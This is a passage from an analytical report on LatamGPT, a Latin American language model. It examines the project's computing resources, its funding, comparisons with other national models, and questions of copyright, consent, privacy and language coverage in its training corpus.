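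The supercomputer at the University of Tarapacá could make the project less reliant on rented computing. Sources disagree about its cost and its role in the first version. Rivero presents it as the infrastructure behind LatamGPT, and Intelligent CIO LATAM calls it a fundamental pillar of the project. Intelligent CIO LATAM isn't very reliable, since the same passage says the corpus has "50 trillion parameters", confusing data with model size. The accounts that say the first version used Amazon's cloud are more convincing, because they include the project's own website, as reported by Levy Daniel. The supercomputer is better understood as a way to train later versions, if someone pays to run it.

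In October, Microsoft signed a two-year memorandum with CENIA that begins with $250,000 in Azure credits, valid until February 2027, along with technical help and joint research. TeleSemana notes that the credits are not cash, so CENIA can spend them only on Microsoft's cloud. They amount to about 70% of what Florez estimated for the continued pre-training of version 1.0. They can help keep the model online and support experiments, but they probably won't pay for a successor. The credits also give CENIA a reason to build its systems around Azure, which would make it harder to leave when they expire.

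### Where the region's computing power is

Even with steady funding, most countries in the region would struggle to train a large model at home. Of the 20 countries in the 2026 Latin American AI Index, Brazil alone has 87.7% of the GPUs, the chips that train and run large models, and 92% of the processing capacity, TeleSemana reported. That leaves 8% of the capacity for the other 19 countries. El Español's *Chile lidera la inteligencia artificial en América Latina* (2026) also gives the 92% figure.

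Brazil's capacity is small by international standards. TeleSemana reports that Germany has 29 times as much, which would be about 27 times the capacity of all 20 countries combined. Argentina leads the region in CPU computing, according to Canal-AR's *ILIA 2026* (2026), but these general-purpose processors are of little use for training large language models.

CENIA produces the index with ECLAC, the United Nations' economic commission for the region, according to ABC Color's *Cepal dice que la región debe "avanzar en apropiación" de la IA* (2026). CENIA's director and chief executive helped coordinate the previous edition, *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026). This is a conflict of interest, because Chile has topped the ranking four years in a row and the index cites LatamGPT as an example of a shared public good. The computing figures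 are less suspect than the overall scores because they favour Brazil.

Chile also compares poorly on funding. About 85% of the countries have a national AI strategy, but only Brazil and Colombia have a budget for theirs. Corvalán (2026), in *Chile lidera por cuarto año índice latinoamericano de IA*, likewise reported that strategies were advancing faster than their funding.

Training in the region would therefore mean either buying many more chips or persuading Brazil to share its own. But Brazil has its own AI plan, worth 23 billion reais (roughly $4 billion), and its own companies to support. Running models is less of a problem. Raúl Katz, a telecommunications economist who spoke at the index's launch, thought the region had enough infrastructure for the use he expected by the end of the decade. This favours a mixed approach in which countries train large models together, or adapt foreign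 ones, and run them at home.

### What other countries chose

Switzerland, Singapore and India have all put public resources into language models, in different ways:

| Project | Starting point | Public support | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatamGPT | Llama 3.1 70B | About $550,000 at first, then other contributions and cloud credits | A 70-billion-parameter model in June 2026 |
| Apertus, Switzerland | Trained from scratch | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in September 2025 |
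| SEA-LION, Singapore | First versions from scratch, later ones on Llama, Gemma and Qwen | National programme of S$70 million (about US$52 million) | Several generations since 2023 |
| Sarvam, India | Mistral Small for its 2025 model, later ones from scratch | Access to 4,096 Nvidia chips for six months | A 24-billion-parameter model in 2025, then models with 30 and 105 billion in 2026 |

By starting from Llama, LatamGPT's team gave up some of the control that Switzerland has over its own model, Apertus. The Swiss team trained the larger Apertus model on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule of thumb took some 50 times as much computation as LatamGPT's continued pre-training. It chose the data itself and could publish the training code, the method for rebuilding the dataset and the weights under a real open-source licence. Apertus is still not a frontier model, and Brookings stresses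 how much sustained public money and central coordination the Swiss approach requires.

SEA-LION, which serves South-East Asian languages, is the closest parallel to LatamGPT. AI Singapore, the national programme behind it, first built its own small models, then switched to adapting other developers' models. It has since used base models from Meta, Google and Alibaba, so no single foreign company can hold it back. The Indonesian companies GoTo and Indosat built their Sahabat-AI models on SEA-LION, which is the kind of reuse CENIA hopes for. But Singapore's programme had nearly a hundred times LatamGPT's starting budget and one government in charge. Brookings argues that Latin America mostly lacks these conditions.

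The Indian start-up Sarvam moved in the opposite direction, from adapting a foreign model to training its own. The investor Deedy Das ridiculed its 2025 model, an adaptation of one from the French company Mistral, for having only 23 downloads after two days. Early downloads are a poor measure of a model's quality, but they do show how hard it is to find users. Sarvam then used the government's chips to train larger models from scratch. An adapted model can thus be a first step towards a country's own, if someone funds the training.

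Canada chose not to build a model. Its Sovereign AI Compute Strategy specifies what the country needs to procure locally, and Levy Daniel cites Canada as an example of a government that states openly what it means by sovereignty.

### Is the money wasted?

Critics of national and regional models have a good argument that the money could be put to better use. General models keep improving without public spending in the region. Levy Daniel suggests that the LatamGPT alliance could expand and check its corpus and jointly press the frontier companies to train on it. If the companies agreed, millions of people would get better answers from the assistants they already use. That might well do more to represent Latin American culture than LatamGPT can.

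Giving companies the region's data would do little for control, though. Florez asks who decides what gets censored, "what gets priced out, what gets deprecated" (withdrawn from service). A company that has the data can still raise its prices or retire a model that a ministry relies on. At the Córdoba forum, an audience member asked what Latin America would do if the United States and China ever switched off, while insisting that this would never happen. A local copy of an open-weights model offers some protection against milder versions of that problem. Being able to train a model also gives governments some leverage in negotiations with suppliers. Juan Pablo Vial of Chile's foreign ministry told the forum that experts who understand how the technology works are better able to regulate it, according to LACIGF.

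The insurance argument doesn't strictly depend on LatamGPT, because a government could download Llama or a newer open model for free. The project adds regional data and people who know how to adapt the next model. About half a million dollars seems a reasonable price for that, even if few people ever use version 1.0. A budget the size of Singapore's would be much harder to justify without evidence that schools, ministries or companies relied on the resulting model.

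## Who agreed to the use of the data, and who can use it now?

CENIA collected much of LatamGPT's corpus through agreements with institutions across the region. The model card on Hugging Face credits an alliance of more than 75 of them. Developers of large language models mostly take text from the web without asking, so these agreements are one of the clearest differences between LatamGPT and the companies its supporters criticise.

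Florez's slides list universities, national libraries and congresses as sources, many of which web crawlers had not yet reached. Brookings gives court decisions from Buenos Aires, library records from Peru and school textbooks from Colombia as examples. El Cronista's *El proyecto que busca poner a América Latina en el mapa* describes a plan to include historical texts, court rulings and papers that nobody had digitised, along with transcripts from national congresses and documents on human rights violations in Uruguay.

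The share of the corpus that came through agreements is less clear. Rivero counts 2.6 million documents from 20 Latin American countries and Spain, totaling more than eight terabytes. If those documents made up the whole corpus of 297 billion tokens, they would average about 114,000 tokens each, the length of a book. At roughly four characters per token, the corpus should take up only about 1.2 terabytes. The team may have discarded most of the raw material during cleaning, or the document count may cover only the part of the corpus that institutions supplied.

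Some of the corpus is synthetic text that the team generated. Florez's slides mention Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, but don't make clear whether the corpus contains any of it. Araujo calls the corpus "permissioned" without giving a breakdown.

The agreements cover only the data CENIA added, not the 15.6 trillion or so tokens on which Meta trained Llama. The model might therefore have learned from a Chilean novelist's book even if the novelist turned CENIA down, because Meta might have collected a copy.

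### An institution's permission and everyone else's

A national library can agree to share its scans, but it usually can't give permission on the writers' behalf, because owning a copy of a book doesn't mean owning its copyright. If Colombia's education ministry commissioned the country's textbooks, it may hold the rights, in which case one agreement is enough. If a commercial publisher holds the rights, a school or ministry that supplied the files may have had no authority to license them.

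Court rulings and parliamentary transcripts raise fewer copyright problems, since many countries exclude official texts from copyright, but they raise more privacy problems. A ruling may name a debtor or a child. A person named in a Uruguayan document on human rights violations may be a victim or a witness, and could hardly have foreseen that it would be used to train a language model. Models sometimes memorise and repeat passages, and can also attach a real name to invented facts. The team could reduce the risk by removing names before training, though a crude filter would also remove the names of historical figures the model is supposed to learn about.

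Copyright law protects Indigenous knowledge poorly. An anthropologist who wrote down a myth in 1950 may have held the copyright in the text, while the community that told it held none. CENIA lists Indigenous peoples and mythology among the corpus's subjects. A community may want a say in whether its stories or medical knowledge go into a model that any company can use, and a university archive can't consent on its behalf.

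The model card addresses only the permissions given by institutions. In it, CENIA says it considered quality, traceability and regional diversity when building the dataset, and tells users not to violate third parties' rights. The card doesn't mention authors' consent, the privacy of people named in records or consultation with Indigenous communities. The agreements with the institutions may cover these matters, but CENIA doesn't appear to have published the agreements.

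The people who used Copuchat, the project's public chat service, supplied their words directly. Whether they meaningfully consented depends on what the service told them before they started typing, and neither Levy Daniel nor Florez quotes a notice. A clear notice would matter because people tell chatbots about their health and their families, and cleaning a conversation afterwards doesn't make up for warning them too late.

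### Why asking limits the corpus

Copyright gives authors control over copying, and preparing a corpus involves making many copies. The team downloads or scans a book, converts it to plain text, removes duplicates and stores the result for training. Lawyers disagree about whether the finished model also contains a copy, but a developer already needs a legal basis for the copies made while preparing the corpus.

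A developer can use a text that is out of copyright without permission, but using a protected text requires either the owner's permission or an exception in the law. A text-and-data-mining exception permits computer analysis of protected works without each owner's permission. Where no such exception exists, a cautious team has to find each owner and agree on terms. The work grows more with the number of owners than with the amount of text, and some owners have died or closed down, leaving no one to ask. A regional project also has to do this under many countries' copyright laws.

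If all 297 billion tokens had come from the 75 institutions, each would have supplied about 4 billion on average. At that rate, CENIA would need nearly 4,000 agreements to match the amount of text Meta used for Llama.

According to TeleSemana, the 2026 Latin American AI Index warns that the lack of specific rules on text and data mining creates a risk of litigation, restricts the training of local models and makes sovereign development more expensive. It uses LatamGPT as its example, noting that agreements gave the project access to data but limited its scale. The index proposes rules that meet the needs of research. CENIA, which co-produces the index, knows this difficulty at first hand and would also benefit from such rules.

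Money probably limited the project's scale too. Based on Florez's estimate, training on ten times as much text would have cost about $3.6 million, more than six times the project's starting budget. An exception to the law would therefore have done more to widen CENIA's choice of texts than to increase their quantity. Recent novels, newspapers and textbooks are good sources for how people in the region write now, but they are also the works most likely to have an owner who refuses permission or never replies.

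### What the law says, and what it should say

*Entre algoritmos y derechos* (Modica Bareiro, 2026) found that most Latin American countries outside Brazil lack either a specific law on using protected works to train AI or an exception that works in practice. Chile's general AI bill was still before its Congress on 11 June 2026 (Deslandes, 2026, *Artificial intelligence*). Until legislators settle the matter, agreements remain the safest course for a publicly funded body like CENIA.

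In October 2026 a committee of Costa Rica's Legislative Assembly removed the only proposed protection for works used in AI training, according to Debrús Jiménez (2026), in *Derechos de autor frente a la IA en pañales*. This is a defeat for authors, but it doesn't give developers an exception to copyright either. Both sides still have to argue from copyright law that wasn't written with language models in mind.

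A coalition of civil-society groups, the Alianza de la Sociedad Civil Latinoamericana para el Acceso Justo al Conocimiento (2023), bases its case for copyright exceptions on a right to research that includes computational analysis. The usual argument is that a scholar who may read a library's books should also be free to analyze them by computer, since a table of word frequencies doesn't replace any of the books. LatamGPT's situation adds an argument about fairness between developers. Meta trained Llama outside the region, where Latin American copyright laws are hard to enforce, so strict rules at home mainly restrict the local teams that try to obey them.

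Lucía Aguerre, a lawyer in Montevideo who doesn't oppose the use of AI, argues in *Inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026) that the real problem is how to encourage innovation without free and unlimited use of other people's intellectual property. This objection is stronger against a language model than against a table of word frequencies, because a model trained on a publisher's exercises can write similar ones for free, and a school may then stop buying the textbook.

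The digital-rights organisation Access Now is concerned with a wider group than copyright owners. After the release of LatamGPT's weights, Giandana Gigena (2026) used the project in *La receta para una inteligencia artificial con sabor latinoamericano* to consider which steps the region should put first in technical innovation. In November, Giandana Gigena (2026) objected in *Gobernanza de datos en la era de la inteligencia artificial* that developers gather data from the web without compensating the communities that look after it. Volunteers who maintain an online archive, for example, may own none of the texts in it, so neither a copyright payment nor a rule requiring only the owners' consent would cover them.

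Much of this disagreement is about who may profit. Authors would more easily accept an exception for non-commercial research, but it might not cover LatamGPT because, although CENIA is a non-profit, the model card lists commercial use among the model's intended purposes. For example, an airline could run a customer-service bot on a model trained on a novel that was collected for a research project.

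European Union law offers a compromise by letting research organisations mine works to which they have lawful access, while other developers may do so only if the owners haven't reserved their rights. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic have moved towards a similar arrangement. In November 2026 they agreed to let websites express a common veto on AI training, which will arrive in phases and with limits, according to Elia (2026), in *OpenAI, Google y Microsoft aceptan vetos web al entrenar IA*. However, a veto puts the burden on owners, and those without the staff of a newspaper group, such as the heirs of a provincial poet, may never hear of it.

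Common rules across the region would save work under any of these systems. El Economista's *América Latina quiere desarrollar IA propia* (2026) reports interest in such rules and in shared computing infrastructure.

### Which languages and places are missing?

Sources differ on which languages the corpus contains. Araujo includes Indigenous languages and praises the project for collecting text that commercial models largely leave out. A February AFP report on SpaceDaily said the training material was mainly Spanish and Portuguese, with Indigenous-language material planned for later. In October, TeleSemana mentioned only Spanish and Portuguese.

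These accounts are compatible if the corpus contains a little Indigenous-language text, perhaps from library collections, but too little for the model to use those languages well. CENIA warns in the model card that performance outside Spanish, Portuguese and English was not a main objective. Latxa's developers used 4.2 billion tokens of Basque. The same amount of Quechua or Guaraní would be 1.4% of LatamGPT's corpus, but it is probably far more than anyone has in digital form. For most Indigenous languages, progress will depend on recording and transcribing speech with the communities' agreement, which is slow work. CENIA expects it will take at least a decade to represent the region's full diversity.

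CENIA presents LatamGPT as a model for Latin America and the Caribbean, but the 20 places listed in the model card are Brazil, Puerto Rico and the region's Spanish-speaking countries. Haiti, Jamaica, Guyana and Suriname are absent. The list also doesn't show how much text came from each country.

### The corpus is still missing

Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can use LatamGPT's weights, but outsiders can't yet use its corpus. Levy Daniel noted in May that the datasets were unavailable. In the June model card, CENIA promised to release the corpus "soon", but the link was a placeholder. CENIA also promised a catalogue describing the sources and how the team selected them. The corpus still wasn't on the project's Hugging Face page in late July, and CENIA doesn't seem to have released it or the catalogue since.

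The team has previously published CHOCLO and a filtered Spanish dataset from 2024, and both are available for download. According to the Spanish dataset's Hugging Face page, the team used Llama 3.1 70B to grade 550,000 samples for educational quality, then used the grades to train a classifier that could score the rest with less compute. It isn't known whether text from either dataset went into the new corpus.

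Copyright may explain the delay. An institution that lets CENIA train on its texts has not necessarily agreed to let it share copies, so publishing them could require a second round of negotiations. CENIA could still publish a catalogue listing only each source, its country and language, and the terms on which CENIA received it. Authors and archives could then check whether their work was included, and researchers could measure how much of the data came from the web and how much from each country. Researchers would need the texts themselves to search for private information or to check whether the training data included CHOCLO's questions.

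### Should the region build data instead?

Araujo asks whether Latin America needs to train a model or should curate data that can shape any model. A good corpus stays useful longer than open weights, which newer models soon replace. Developers could search the corpus for relevant passages, include examples from it in prompts, use it for cheaper fine-tuning or offer it as a tool that AI agents consult. Levy Daniel instead wants the alliance to press the large companies to train on the corpus.

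These proposals conflict. If CENIA publishes the corpus for anyone to use, companies can take it without offering anything in return. If it withholds the corpus to bargain with them, the region's universities and start-ups have to wait. CENIA could perhaps charge large firms and let everyone else use the corpus for free, but the institutions, and probably many of the authors, would have to agree.

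Large companies would have little reason to refuse a clean, properly licensed corpus, but they might find it hard to use well. Training on the whole corpus lifted LatamGPT only about two points above Llama on CHOCLO, and a frontier company would mix the same text into many trillions of other tokens. A larger model might learn more from each rare fact, but the company would probably still have to give the regional text extra weight, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had.

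Search looks more promising, given how much it improved a small model's answers to questions about Latin American culture. The Open Knowledge Foundation (2026) is designing a toolkit that connects valuable public datasets to AI systems through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for models to query outside sources. The toolkit is meant to produce correct answers that link to their sources. This approach also gives institutions more control than training does. A library that answers queries from its own server can correct a record or withdraw it at a community's request, but it can't remove a text from a model already trained on it.

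Somebody would still have to pay for the scanning, transcription and legal work, and open data brings in no revenue. The obvious candidates are LatamGPT's funders, which according to Levy Daniel were CAF, the Inter-American Development Bank and Chile's science ministry. Florez estimates that skipping the continued pre-training would have freed about $360,000, which would be useful for a digitisation project but is a small sum for 20 countries. Politicians may be harder to persuade, because a president can unveil a language model on television, and a catalogue of court records is unlikely to get the same publicity.

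A region that only curated data would also lose experience in training large models, which is one of the better reasons for having built LatamGPT. It could keep some of that experience by training models to test its data. This is the surest way to find out whether a corpus improves a model, and models much smaller than LatamGPT would be enough for most of these tests.
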